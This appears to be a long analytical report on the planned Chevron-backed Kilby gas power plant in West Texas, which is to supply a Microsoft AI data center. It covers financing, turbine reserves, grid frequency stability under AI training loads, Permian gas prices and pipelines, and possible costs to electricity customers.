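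In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Chevron reported adjusted free cash flow of $15.4 billion, more than twice the reported cost of the plant. Joulent will find it harder to fund its share. If it owns half of a $7 billion project, it needs $3.5 billion, and the $1.75 billion from National Grid Ventures would cover only half of that even if Joulent spent all of it on Kilby. Loans could supply the rest, but lenders to a single project normally require permits and a signed construction contract before they release any money, so Joulent's financing may depend on the same unfinished work.

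### Kilby in Chevron's budgets

Chevron began budgeting for Kilby before it had a contract. Its 2026 budget, published in December 2025, included spending on the power business, with a footnote that the accounting was "pending final commercial agreements". Gustavson told a JPMorgan conference that the Microsoft project was already part of the company's financial guidance for the year (De Lombaerde, 2026, *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft*).

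In July, Bonner said Kilby was in the long-term plans for both affiliate spending and Chevron's main budget, called organic spending, which covers companies Chevron controls. This would make sense for a project that started inside Chevron and was moving into a joint venture.

Bonner also said that the long-term range for organic spending, $18 billion to $21 billion a year, had always allowed for a power project. The 2027 budget of $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion is within that range (EconoTimes, *Chevron Targets Up to $19.5 Billion in Organic Capital Spending for 2027*, 2026). Chevron can therefore build Kilby without asking shareholders to accept a higher limit.

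There is no published figure for Kilby alone, but the affiliate budget gives a rough upper limit on the part of Kilby's spending that it covers. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that about $1.4 billion of that budget will go to the Tengiz field and the New Energies division in 2027. Tengiz accounted for about a quarter of affiliate spending in the 2026 budget, or roughly $0.4 billion. If spending there stays the same in 2027, about $1 billion is left for New Energies, which has other projects besides Kilby. That would be a plausible amount for one year of a project that will take until 2031 to complete.

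The potential income is also modest by Chevron's standards. Half of the $1.12 billion in the illustration is $560 million a year, before taxes and loan payments. Gustavson told the JPMorgan conference that power could eventually bring in "billions of dollars in terms of free cash flow". Reaching that level would take several plants of this size.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign that Chevron had announced its final investment decision (FID). The project's inclusion in the 2027 budget does not show that the decision has been made, since the 2026 budget also included the project, when there was no contract. Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) gave early 2026 as the date for the decision, which has since slipped to the end of the year. The last earnings call scheduled before that deadline was on 30 October, and the 2027 budget followed on 2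 December.

Chevron could still decide on time, because it does not need an earnings call to announce an investment. A delay of a few weeks would matter little if the permits and the construction price were nearly settled. A longer delay would make it harder to deliver first power in 2028, because developers normally wait for the final investment decision before committing to the main construction contracts.

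## How a power plant without a grid connection supplies a data center

Kilby will start up without a connection to the Texas grid, so if a turbine fails, replacement power has to come from other equipment on the site. Operators of data centers on the public grid rarely have to think about this, because the grid operator arranges the replacement.

### What a grid does for a large customer

ERCOT operates the grid that serves most of Texas, where demand can reach about 85 gigawatts (GW) on a hot day. If a 330-megawatt (MW) turbine on that grid fails, ERCOT loses supply equal to about 0.4% of that demand, and other plants that it pays to stand ready replace the lost power. A turbine of the same size would provide about 12% of Kilby's 2.67 GW.

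The grid also keeps frequency steady. American generators produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and all the large machines on a grid turn in step. The machines slow down and the frequency falls when customers use more power than the plants supply, and the frequency rises when they use less. If it strays too far, equipment disconnects itself, which can turn a small fault into a blackout. On a grid, the heavy rotating parts of hundreds of generators resist changes in speed, which gives operators time to respond. This resistance is called inertia, and Kilby will have much less of it because it will have fewer machines.

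After a total shutdown, an isolated plant needs its own source of power, such as batteries or diesel generators, because it can't draw on the grid to run its pumps, fans and starting motors.

Until Kilby joins the grid, it will rely on many generating units and a battery system that serves as a "synthetic reserve", Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, said in Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026). The batteries are meant to absorb changes in the data center's demand and steady the system when a generator fails. Boland did not give their size.

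### Simple cycle, combined cycle and heat rate

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding mixture to spin a shaft connected to a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust goes up the stack while still hot enough to boil water. A combined-cycle plant sends the exhaust through a boiler and uses the steam to drive a second turbine, which produces more electricity from the same amount of gas. Simple-cycle plants are cheaper and quicker to build, and reach full output sooner after starting.

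Engineers compare simple-cycle and combined-cycle plants by heat rate, the fuel energy a plant burns to make one unit of electricity. In the United States they usually measure it in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, and a lower number means a more efficient plant. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu, so a plant's efficiency is 3,412 divided by its heat rate. A large modern turbine has a heat rate of about 9,000 (38% efficiency) in simple cycle and about 6,200 (55%) in combined cycle.

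Kilby would use both types. Chevron did not publish a detailed layout in June, as Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) noted, but Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant*, a database entry that draws on the air permit documents, lists the machines. Three of the large GE Vernova turbines, model 7HA.02, would run in simple cycle. Two combined-cycle blocks are listed at about 556 MW each, which fits one 7HA.02 and one steam turbine per block. The rest would be 12 Titan 350 and 29 Titan 130 turbines from Solar Turbines, all in simple cycle.

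The expected emissions are consistent with this mixture. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, a form that Energy Forge One filed with the state's environmental regulator, does not give the cycle type, but it lists proposed emissions of 11.55 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, so the plant would burn about 197 trillion Btu a year. If all the listed machines ran at full output all year, they would produce about 25.1 million megawatt-hours. The average heat rate would then be about 7,900 Btu per kilowatt-hour, well below the simple-cycle figure and well above the combined-cycle one. The real average would be higher if the emissions figure is based on some machines running for only part of the year.

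A developer with a grid connection can choose a more efficient design. In neighboring Ward County, Competitive Power Ventures plans a plant with only combined-cycle units. According to the *Preliminary Air Permit*, it would produce 1,320 MW from two gas turbines and two steam turbines. One failure could therefore cut output by half, which a single isolated customer could hardly accept. Energy Connects' *Texas Backs Permian Gas-Fired Power Plant With $1.1 Billion Loan* (2025) reports that the state is lending to the project to strengthen power supplies after the 2021 blackouts.

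### The order of construction

Chevron plans to start with 12 smaller turbines, add seven larger ones later and connect to the ERCOT grid in 2030–31, according to RBN Energy's (2026) description of a chart from Chevron's July results. Blum identifies the smaller turbines as Titan 350s.

Energy Forge One's requests to connect to the grid give a more detailed timetable. Infrasure's *Kilby1 Part 1 Small Block Simple Cycle*, a copy of an entry in ERCOT's queue, lists a proposed 371 MW, matching the 12 Titan 350s, for November 2027. Infrasure's *Kilby1 Part 4 Large Block Simple Cycle* lists 950 MW for April 2028, and its *Kilby1 Part 6 Large Block Combined Cycle* lists 1,056 MW for July 2029. These proposed dates are probably construction targets, since Chevron's chart puts the grid connection later. The November 2027 date is also earlier than the 2028 start of power that Chevron announced in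 June.

Starting with small machines limits how much power the plant loses when one fails. With 12 Titan 350s of about 31 MW each, the plant can lose one and still supply about 342 MW. The first large turbine adds 330 MW of capacity but is in effect a spare, because the small machines would have to carry the whole load if it failed. The amount the plant can guarantee after losing its largest machine therefore rises only to 373 MW. The second large turbine raises it to 703 MW, because one large turbine would still be running if the other failed.

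Some developers use only much smaller units. Oil & Gas Watch describes a plan for Midland County with 3,428 engines totaling 1,543 MW, or about 0.45 MW each. Losing one engine would barely reduce the plant's output, but the owner would have thousands of them to maintain.

The number of large turbines at Kilby is unclear from published sources. The permit documents appear to include five 7HA.02 turbines, the number Gustavson said in November 2025 that Chevron had dedicated to West Texas, but the July chart shows seven large turbines. Chevron may have added the other two it had reserved, or the chart may count the steam turbines in the two combined-cycle blocks. The permit could also change, since it was still a proposal when the state regulator held a meeting about it on 10 June, according to TCEQ's *Public Meeting* (2026).

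### A reserve calculation

Manufacturers rate gas turbines at sea level and 59°F. Pecos is about 2,600 feet above sea level, where the air is about 9% thinner, and a turbine that takes in less air produces less power. Hot air is thinner too, and on a 100°F afternoon it can reduce output by roughly another 10%. Together these effects leave about 82% of the rated output (0.91 × 0.90).

The table shows the capacities of the machines in the permit documents after that reduction, alongside the capacities in the database entry. All figures are in rounded megawatts.

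| Machines | Maker's rating, each | Total rating | On a hot day at Pecos | Global Energy Monitor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Titan 350 | 38 | 456 | 374 | 373 |
| 29 Titan 130 | 16.5 | 479 | 392 | 393 |
| 3 7HA.02, simple cycle | 384 | 1,152 | 945 | 990 |
| 2 7HA.02 combined-cycle blocks | 573 | 1,146 | 940 | 1,111 |
| Total | | 3,233 | 2,651 | 2,868 |

The close match for the smaller turbines suggests that the capacities in the permit documents already allow for heat and altitude. The 18% reduction is probably too large for the combined-cycle blocks, because steam turbines lose less output in hot weather. The plant's hot-day capacity is therefore likely between 2,651 and 2,868 MW.

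A combined-cycle block counts as the largest unit because its steam turbine stops when its gas turbine does. Without one block, the plant would have between 2,181 and 2,312 MW, which is enough for a 2,000 MW campus but at least 350 MW short of 2,670 MW.

The result is similar if Chevron builds seven large simple-cycle turbines and 12 Titan 350s. Using the database's figures, their combined output is 2,683 MW, close to the 2.67 GW in the contract. Without one large turbine, it falls to 2,353 MW. The close match suggests, but doesn't confirm, that 2.67 GW is the combined output of all the machines rather than what Chevron can supply when one is out of service.

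Chevron called the 2.67 GW "firm" in July. To supply that much with a large turbine out of service, it would need more generators than either list contains. Seven large turbines and all 41 smaller ones would be enough, since they could still supply 2,746 MW after losing one large turbine. Batteries could cover short failures but not a weeks-long turbine overhaul. The contract may also define firm capacity less strictly, for example by allowing a set number of hours of reduced supply each year.

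### Why the plant is larger than the campus

Microsoft gives the campus's size as 2 GW, about a quarter less than the plant's capacity. Neither company has explained the difference, so any explanation is an inference.

The 2 GW may refer only to the servers. In a new data center, cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment typically add 10% to 30% to the servers' demand. At 20%, a campus with 2 GW of servers would draw 2.4 GW. Cooling needs the most power on hot afternoons, when the turbines produce the least.

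Some of the difference may also be reserve. If 2 GW is the whole campus's demand, the extra 670 MW equals about two large turbines, a sensible margin for an isolated plant. However, the contract is for 2.67 GW of firm capacity, which should not include the reserve. Microsoft may also have bought more than it needs at first to leave room for growth. The difference is most likely a combination of cooling and reserve, with "firm" used loosely.

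### How AI training moves the load

Ordinary data centers serve many users whose requests arrive at different times, so their total power demand changes gradually. When a data center trains a large AI model, thousands of processors work on the same job in step. They compute at high power, then wait while they exchange results, and their power use drops together. Demand can also fall when the system saves its progress or a fault stops the job. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, reports large changes in demand in less than a second and finds that such data centers require higher reserve margins.

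*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes as fast as 193.7 MW per second in a power trace derived from a training job on Nvidia's H100 processors. GE Vernova lists a ramp rate of about 60 MW per minute for a 7HA.02 turbine, so seven of them could together change their output by about 7 MW per second. The fastest change in the trace was nearly 28 times that rate. The trace came from one job on processors that will be several years old when Kilby opens, so it indicates the scale of the problem but can't predict how quickly power demand will change at Microsoft's campus.

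The pattern of the changes matters as well as their speed. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models three typical patterns: brief dips while processors synchronize, bursts of computing separated by idle periods, and long square waves. In some jobs, power also fluctuates faster, at 5 to 30 Hz, during the high-power phase. Using a trained model, called inference, may cause smaller swings than training because fewer servers work in step. Microsoft has not said how much of the campus will be for training.

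Repeated changes in a data center's power demand can damage a turbine if they match a frequency at which its shaft naturally twists. Large turbine generators commonly have several of these frequencies between 10 and 50 Hz. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a sustained oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz in data center load on the Virginia utility Dominion's network in 2022–2023. The review does not attribute the oscillation to AI training, but the case shows that data centers can produce oscillations in that range. Kilby's designers would have to compare the shaft frequencies of every turbine model on the site with the frequencies of the load changes Microsoft expects.

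### Smoothing the swings

Microsoft can reduce the swings before they reach the plant. Software can start jobs gradually, stagger them or give processors meaningless work during pauses, which wastes electricity but keeps their power use from falling as far. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also mentions power smoothing in the processors and energy storage in the server racks. Storage close to the processors can respond very quickly and keeps the fluctuations out of the rest of the campus's wiring.

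Inertia helps with changes that last a second or less. Suppose seven large turbines and 12 small ones are running, and their rotating parts store enough energy to supply full output for five seconds, which is typical for such machines. If demand fell by 500 MW for one second and nothing else responded, the frequency would rise by about 1.1 Hz. Frequency on the ERCOT grid normally stays within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60 Hz, although an isolated plant could allow a wider range.

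Large batteries can charge when demand falls and discharge when it rises. The most useful kind for an isolated plant is a grid-forming battery, whose electronics set the voltage and frequency instead of following those of the grid. However, *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites earlier work in which a grid-forming battery offset only 40% to 60% of the fluctuations, depending on grid conditions, and calls the design of better controls an open problem. In the example above, if batteries offset half of the 500 MW drop, the frequency would still rise by more than half a hertz. Kilby will therefore probably need smoothing inside the data center as well as the batteries Boland described.

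### What happens when a large turbine fails

Suppose the plant has seven large turbines and 12 small ones, all in simple cycle, and the campus draws 2,000 MW. One large turbine is running at its full 330 MW when a fault makes it trip, meaning its protection system shuts it down at once. The other 18 turbines are producing 1,670 MW and can reach 2,353 MW.

At the moment of the trip, demand has not changed. The remaining generators supply the missing 330 MW from the energy in their rotating parts, and they begin to slow down. The initial rate is:

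rate of frequency change = lost power × 60 Hz / (2 × stored energy)

If the remaining machines store energy equal to five seconds of their rated output, they hold about 11,800 megawatt-seconds, and the frequency falls by about 0.84 Hz per second. If the machines on ERCOT's grid held 200,000 megawatt-seconds, a plausible figure, the frequency there would fall by 0.05 Hz per second after the same failure.

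The batteries have to respond within a fraction of a second. If they did not respond, the frequency would fall in about 0.8 seconds to 59.3 Hz, the level at which ERCOT's protection systems begin to disconnect customers. If the batteries supplied the full 330 MW after 0.2 seconds, the frequency would stop falling at about 59.8 Hz.

Over the next minute, the controls on the other turbines add fuel. The six remaining large machines can together raise their output by about 360 MW per minute, so they replace the lost power in about 55 seconds. As they do, the batteries gradually reduce their output. The batteries would deliver only about 2.5 megawatt-hours in total, so the power they can deliver at once matters far more here than the energy they store.

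The plant would then have 353 MW to spare, enough to cover the loss of another large turbine. Operators would recharge the batteries and find out why the first turbine stopped.

If the campus had been drawing 2,670 MW, every turbine would already have been near its limit, and the trip would leave the plant 317 MW short. Batteries would need to store at least 317 megawatt-hours to fill that gap for an hour, and Microsoft would have to cut its demand by about 12% before they ran out. It could do that by pausing training jobs if the plant's controls could send the signal quickly and the data center responded automatically.

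A sudden loss of demand could be even more dangerous. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to disconnect. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) calls it the first such grid-scale event that a regulator documented. The grid covering most of the eastern United States could absorb the loss. At Kilby, the same loss from a 2,000 MW campus would leave the turbines producing four times as much power as the campus was still using, and the frequency would start rising at more than 3 Hz per second. The turbines would have to cut their fuel almost at once or shut down to avoid spinning too fast. Microsoft can lower this risk by setting its equipment to tolerate brief voltage dips instead of switching to backup power.

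### Whether an isolated plant can match the grid

Chevron cites its experience with off-grid power as one reason to expect Kilby to be reliable. Gustavson said in July that the company has run its own power supplies in very remote places around the world, where no grid was available and reliability had to be very high. That experience is relevant, but Chevron gave no figures for how often those systems failed, and oil and gas facilities do not normally change their demand as quickly as an AI training cluster.

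Spare machines can make an isolated plant very reliable if the machines fail independently. Suppose each of seven large turbines is out of service 5% of the time, the small ones always work and the campus needs 2,000 MW. With 12 Titan 350s, the plant falls short only when at least three large turbines are out together, or about 33 hours a year. With the 29 Titan 130s as well, it falls short only when at least four are out, or less than two hours a year. American grid planners commonly aim for a supply shortage on no more than one day in ten years, so the larger plant would be in a similar range.

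The result depends heavily on demand. If the campus needed the full 2.67 GW and the plant had only the 12 Titan 350s and seven large turbines, an outage at any of the large turbines would cause a shortage, and at least one would be out about 30% of the time. Chevron could schedule maintenance for periods when Microsoft needs less power, but a data center that runs day and night has few such periods.

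A single cause, such as a loss of gas supply, can stop many turbines at once, including the spares. Global Energy Monitor lists natural gas as Kilby's only fuel, so there is no sign that the plant could burn oil in an emergency. During the winter storm of February 2021, ice and power failures at wells and processing plants helped cut Texas gas production by almost half. Batteries that last a few hours would not power a 2 GW campus through a storm lasting several days.

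In the same storm, ERCOT ordered power cuts that affected millions of homes, and the grid's frequency fell so low that the whole system came close to collapse. Texas has since required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather. An isolated plant that kept its gas supply would be safe from such cuts, and Chevron could protect its own wells and pipelines to keep gas flowing to Kilby. But if the gas stopped, Kilby could lose all its power, while ERCOT would lose only part of its supply because it also has wind, solar, nuclear and coal plants.

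Microsoft may not need every part of the campus to be as reliable as the grid. A training job can usually resume from its last saved point, and the company can serve some users from data centers elsewhere. Interruptions would still be expensive because the processors would sit idle, but a planned reduction in power is much less harmful than a blackout.

The connection to ERCOT in 2030–31 would let Kilby draw power from the grid when its own machines fail. Argus reports that the project has already secured the equipment for it, although Gustavson told Blum there was no urgency to join. Until then, the campus's reliability will depend partly on how fast Microsoft adds servers. If it adds them more slowly than Chevron adds turbines, the plant will have plenty of spare capacity. If Microsoft uses each block of power as soon as it becomes available, a single large turbine failure could force it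 to cut its computing.

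## Natural gas from the Permian Basin as fuel

Kilby would mostly burn associated gas, which comes out of oil wells along with the oil whatever the price of gas. In the first half of 2026, the Permian Basin had so much of it that sellers at Waha, the pipeline hub whose price is the benchmark for Permian gas, often had to pay buyers to take it. But the plant will need fuel for 20 years from 2028, so its costs depend on how long the surplus lasts.

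### Why oil companies produce gas at a loss

Oil in a deep reservoir contains dissolved gas. When a well lowers the pressure, the gas comes out of the oil and flows up with it. A company can't produce the oil without the gas, so it decides whether to run a well based on the income from both.

Permian wells produced nearly 4,200 cubic feet of gas per barrel of oil in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) analysis *Permian natural gas production increased faster than crude oil* (Ameen and Cook, 2026). That gas contains about 4.4 million Btu. American oil averaged $84 a barrel from January to July 2026, according to *United States on Track for Record Natural Gas Production in 2026* (CleanTechnica, 2026), a reprint of another EIA analysis. If a company sold a barrel at that price and paid $3.45 per million Btu to get rid of the gas, it would lose about $15 on the gas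 and still have $69 left, far more than it usually costs to keep an existing well running.

For a well with a much higher share of gas, at 20,000 cubic feet per barrel, disposing of the gas would use up about $72 of the $84. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Commodity Price* page, Permian Resources and Devon Energy were shutting in some wells by June, while other producers burned off gas to keep selling oil.

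### How full pipelines lower the Waha price

Henry Hub is a pipeline junction in Louisiana whose gas price is the national benchmark. When the pipelines out of West Texas have room, traders can buy gas at Waha and sell it near the Gulf Coast, so the Waha and Henry Hub prices differ by little more than the cost of shipping. When the pipelines are full, sellers have to find buyers for any extra gas in West Texas, where demand is small. Sellers without reserved pipeline space undercut each other, and the Waha price can fall below zero because stopping the wells would cost them their oil income.

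The gap between gas prices at Waha and Henry Hub shows how scarce pipeline capacity is. EIA (2024) reports that Waha prices averaged 42 cents per million Btu below Henry Hub in the second half of 2021 and $2.07 below it from the start of 2024 to late summer.

The table combines Henry Hub prices from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published on 10 November, with Waha figures from a 28 May Reuters story in Pipeline & Gas Journal. Prices are per million Btu.

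| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Hub, average | $3.53 | $3.37 (forecast for the full year) |
| Waha, average | $1.15 | −$2.38 (to late May) |
| Trading days with Waha below zero | 39 | 87 (to late May) |

*Permian gas-pipeline debottlenecking advancing at full speed* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026) gives a higher count, 118 of the first 131 days of 2026, probably because it includes weekends. The longest run below zero lasted from 4 February to 12 June, when Waha averaged −$3.45, according to *New US pipeline brings relief to Permian gas prices* (Swanson, 2026). The daily index reached its record low of −$9.45 on 24 April. Fortune (2026) had reported a lower price of −$9.75 in March, probably for a single trade rather than a daily average.

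Prices rose above zero on 15 June, a few days after the pipeline company Kinder Morgan started up an expansion of its Gulf Coast Express line. Swanson also credits hot weather and the end of restrictions on another pipeline. Later in the summer the gap with the Henry Hub price narrowed to 55 cents, the smallest since December 2024, according to RBN Energy.

### The supply plan and the plant's daily use

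Chevron will build a roughly 20-mile pipeline from the power plant to Waha, Joulent's Brian Boland told Argus. The plant won't necessarily burn gas from Chevron's own wells, because gas from different producers mixes in the pipelines after processing plants remove water, impurities and liquids such as propane. Chevron can deliver gas at one point on the network and take out the same amount at Waha.

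The hub connection also lets the plant buy gas from other producers if Chevron's wells fall short. But a break in the 20-mile line would cut off the only supply route that Boland described.

The plant's daily fuel use is its output multiplied by 24 hours and by its heat rate. At 2,670 megawatts, it would produce 64,080 megawatt-hours a day. The heat rate would be roughly 6.4 million Btu per megawatt-hour if all the units were combined-cycle and roughly 9 million if all were simple-cycle. Kilby's mix of the two averages about 7.9 million, judging by its proposed emissions.

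| Heat rate (million Btu per megawatt-hour) | Fuel per day (million Btu) | Gas per day (billion cubic feet) | Share of 25 billion cubic feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 410,000 | 0.40 | 1.6% |
| 7.9 | 506,000 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 9.0 | 577,000 | 0.56 | 2.2% |

Boland's figure of 25 billion cubic feet a day for Permian output is rounded. RBN Energy put output at 22.1 billion in one week of July, while the EIA analysis that CleanTechnica reprinted forecasts an average of 29.2 billion for 2026. The EIA figure probably includes liquids that processing plants later remove. Kilby's share of output is close to 2% on either estimate.

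Chevron alone could probably supply the plant. If gas makes up a quarter of its Permian output, the company produces about 1.5 billion cubic feet a day there, three times what Kilby would need.

### What the fuel would cost

The fuel cost of a megawatt-hour is the price of gas multiplied by the heat rate. The last column is calculated for full output all year at the average heat rate of 7.9.

| Gas price per million Btu | Cost per megawatt-hour at 6.4 | At 7.9 | At 9.0 | Cost per year |
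|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $6.40 | $7.90 | $9.00 | $185 million |
| $3 | $19.20 | $23.70 | $27.00 | $554 million |
| $5 | $32.00 | $39.50 | $45.00 | $924 million |

In the earlier example with a 15% return, the plant's capital cost came to about $48 per megawatt-hour at full use. Fuel would cost as much only if gas reached about $6.

Gas has been much cheaper at Waha than at Henry Hub, but the gap changes quickly. At the average 2025 gap of $2.38, a plant of this size would have saved about $440 million a year by buying at Waha. At the 55-cent gap of summer 2026, it would save about $100 million a year. Either the plant's owners or Microsoft would keep the saving, depending on the contract.

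### Whether the fuel will stay cheap for 20 years

The case for lasting cheap fuel has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Permian oil production will stay high until the late 2040s.
2. While it does, the wells will also produce large amounts of gas.
3. The pipelines will remain too small to carry all that gas away.
4. Gas at Waha will therefore stay cheap.

Boland told Argus that sustained oil production would keep gas volumes high, that excess supply would persist, and that even surging demand from data centers was unlikely to change prices much. Joulent is selling power plants that depend on this gas, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

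#### Oil production

In October 2025, Chevron's Mike Wirth said that the Permian as a whole was "probably plateauing" but that the outlook could easily change, according to Argus Media's *Permian output 'probably plateauing'* (2025). Chevron is also choosing to hold its own production roughly level. On Chevron's July 2026 earnings call, Wirth said that output was still rising slowly and that the company had thousands of places left to drill.

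Chevron's Permian gas output would be enough for Kilby even if it stayed at today's level. On the assumption above, it would have to fall by two-thirds before it could no longer cover the plant's needs.

The gas supply is more likely to decline in the later years of the contract. Output from a shale well drops steeply in its first year or two, so companies must keep drilling to hold production steady. EIA (2026) reports that oil companies need about $63 a barrel to break even in the Delaware Basin, the part of the Permian that includes Reeves County, and $69 in the Midland Basin. Oil averaged only $65 in 2025, before the war with Iran raised prices. Several years at or below that price would slow drilling and eventually reduce the supply of gas. High oil production looks likely into the 2030s, but nobody can predict production in the 2040s with much confidence.

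#### Gas from the oil wells

The availability of Permian gas is the deal's best-supported premise. Permian gas production rose by 60% between 2021 and 2025, while oil production rose by 39%, according to Ameen and Cook. As a reservoir loses pressure, gas flows more easily than oil, so each barrel comes with more gas. The ratio of gas to oil rose by 16% over those four years. If it rose by another 16% while oil production stayed flat, gas production would still grow from 27.6 billion to about 32 billion cubic feet a day.

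The wells that companies shut in during 2026 are a limited exception. S&P Global reported in late June that companies were bringing curtailed wells back after about a week of positive prices.

#### Pipeline capacity

The third premise is the weakest because companies are building a lot of pipelines. Swanson's list from July has seven projects:

| Project | Destination | Planned completion | Capacity (billion cubic feet a day) |
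|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Coast Express expansion | South Texas | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.6 |
| Blackcomb | South Texas | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 |
| Hugh Brinson, phase 1 | Dallas area | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1.5 |
| Hugh Brinson, phase 2 | Dallas area | First quarter of 2027 | 0.7 |
| Wahalajara expansion | Mexico | First quarter of 2027 | 0.3 |
| Eiger | Houston area | Mid-2028 | 3.7 |
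| Desert Southwest | New Mexico and Arizona | Fourth quarter of 2029 | 2.3 |

The total was 11.6 billion cubic feet a day and has grown since. In August, a venture led by the pipeline company WhiteWater committed to Solitude, a pair of large pipelines from the Permian to the Houston area, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Pipelines* page.

Pipeline capacity should grow faster than production before Kilby starts. RBN Energy (2026) expects output of about 23.9 billion cubic feet a day at the end of 2026 and more than 25 billion at the end of 2027, up about 3 billion from July 2026. The four projects due after the Gulf Coast Express expansion and before 2028 add 5 billion cubic feet a day of capacity. Traders seem to expect the same. AEGIS Hedging, an adviser to energy companies, notes that Waha futures for 2027 are much closer to Henry Hub prices than those for 2026.

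Producers are more cautious. In June, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked executives at 24 Permian companies when there would be enough pipeline capacity to keep Waha gas prices above zero during maintenance. Swanson reports that two-thirds did not expect it until 2027.

Past experience partly supports Boland's view. After the Matterhorn pipeline opened in late 2024, the gap between Waha and Henry Hub prices narrowed, but it still averaged $2.38 over the following year. Permian gas output grew by about 2.6 billion cubic feet a day each year from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, producers would fill 11.6 billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity in about four and a half years, and Waha could be in surplus again in the early 2030s. A large discount would then encourage companies to build more pipelines. Over 20 years, the discount on Kilby's gas will probably widen and narrow several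 times.

#### Exports and other data centers

Many of the new pipelines lead toward the Gulf Coast, where companies export gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG). EIA expects US LNG exports to rise from 15.1 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 19 billion in 2027. Exporters have a strong reason to build more capacity, because gas futures in Europe and East Asia averaged more than $28 per million Btu in October. The US price at Henry Hub was $2.61 on 4 November, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Too Much Gas, Too Little Cold* (2026).

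With enough pipelines, the Waha price would follow Henry Hub, but Kilby's fuel would not necessarily be expensive. EIA expects Henry Hub to average $2.88 in 2027, despite the extra exports, because production is growing faster than demand. At that price, Kilby's fuel would cost about $23 per megawatt-hour. If Henry Hub returned to its 2022 average of more than $6, the same fuel would cost about $50.

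Data centers could also use some of the surplus. One plant needs only a small share of Permian gas, as Boland says, but the price depends on the much smaller amount that the pipelines can't carry. The Gulf Coast Express expansion added only 0.57 billion cubic feet a day of pipeline capacity, not much more than Kilby would burn, and it helped end four months of negative prices. Joulent says it has about 25 gigawatts of projects in development. If it built them all in the Permian with the same mix of machines as Kilby, they would burn about 4.6 billion cubic feet a day. However, some are in other regions, and Joulent may never build many of them.

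Other developers also want Permian gas. Kinder Morgan plans a pipeline called Permian Link to supply power plants for an unnamed hyperscaler starting in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Gas Withdrawals Hit Record as Pipeline for Hyperscaler Targets 2030* (2026).

Kilby is therefore likely to have enough gas for most of its contract, but much less likely to get a steep discount for 20 years. A cautious planner would budget for prices close to Henry Hub and treat any years of very cheap gas as a bonus.

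### What a gas producer gains by selling electricity

Chevron's largest gain may come from oil. At the 2025 gas-to-oil ratio, the gas that Kilby would burn each day is produced alongside about 117,000 barrels of oil, worth nearly $10 million at $84 a barrel. RBN Energy (2026) calls the difficulty of moving gas out of West Texas a major constraint on oil production. When the pipelines are full, a large customer 20 miles from Waha lets producers keep pumping oil that they might otherwise have to leave in the ground. This benefit mostly disappears when the pipelines have room, because the gas could go elsewhere.

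Electricity also brings in more revenue than the gas used to produce it. A million Btu of gas sold for an average of $1.15 at Waha in 2025. At Kilby, the same amount of gas would produce about 127 kilowatt-hours, which would earn the plant about $6 at the $48 rate in the illustration, before any charge for fuel. Most of the $6 would pay for the plant, so Chevron's gain would be the return on its investment rather than extra profit on the gas.

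The income would also be steadier. In 2026 the price of gas at Waha rose from below −$9 to above $1 in about two months, while a take-or-pay customer would have owed the same amount throughout.

A producer can avoid low Waha prices without building a power plant. Devon is helping to fund the Solitude pipelines, which will carry its gas to markets near Houston, where prices are higher. Devon's income will still rise and fall with the price of gas there, but it won't depend on one customer.

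## What the project could cost electricity customers and taxpayers

Kilby's developers say that other electricity customers will not pay for Microsoft's power. Boland told Argus that the arrangement shields ordinary households and businesses that pay utility bills. Chevron was more cautious in June, saying only that the project aims to "mitigate impacts on the regional grid". Boland's claim is strong for the plant's first years, when it has no grid connection, but it is weaker after the plant connects, and it does not cover the tax breaks.

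The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The plant is new, so Microsoft will not take power that other customers already use.
2. Private companies will pay for the plant, so its cost will not appear on anyone else's bill.
3. The campus will not use the grid, so it will not raise demand there or require new lines and reserves.
4. Other customers' bills will therefore not rise because of the campus.

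Kilby could affect other customers even without supplying the grid, because it will compete with other power projects for gas, turbines and workers wherever its electricity goes. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a power plant can affect other customers only through the grid.

### How a large grid customer raises other people's bills

The project could raise electricity bills by pushing up wholesale prices. In ERCOT's market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment largely sets the price for all of them, so extra demand raises the price for everyone. If customers are using 60,000 MW at $40 per megawatt-hour and a new 2,000 MW data center pushes the price to $42, the data center pays $84,000 an hour and the other customers together pay an extra $120,000 an hour. Households on fixed-price plans would notice only when they renewed. Higher prices also encourage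 companies to build more plants, but that takes years.

New power lines are another cost. Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage network among all the grid's customers based on each customer group's demand during the busiest 15 minutes of each month from June through September, a method called four coincident peak. At roughly $70 per kilowatt a year, a data center drawing 2,000 MW from the grid during those intervals would pay about $140 million a year. If it ran on its own generators during those four intervals, it could pay almost nothing, and other customers would have to cover the difference.

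ERCOT also pays some power plants to stand ready and passes that cost on to customers. It may have to buy more of these reserves if large data centers can drop off the grid all at once.

Kilby avoids all three costs while it is isolated, and Microsoft will pay for its own reserves.

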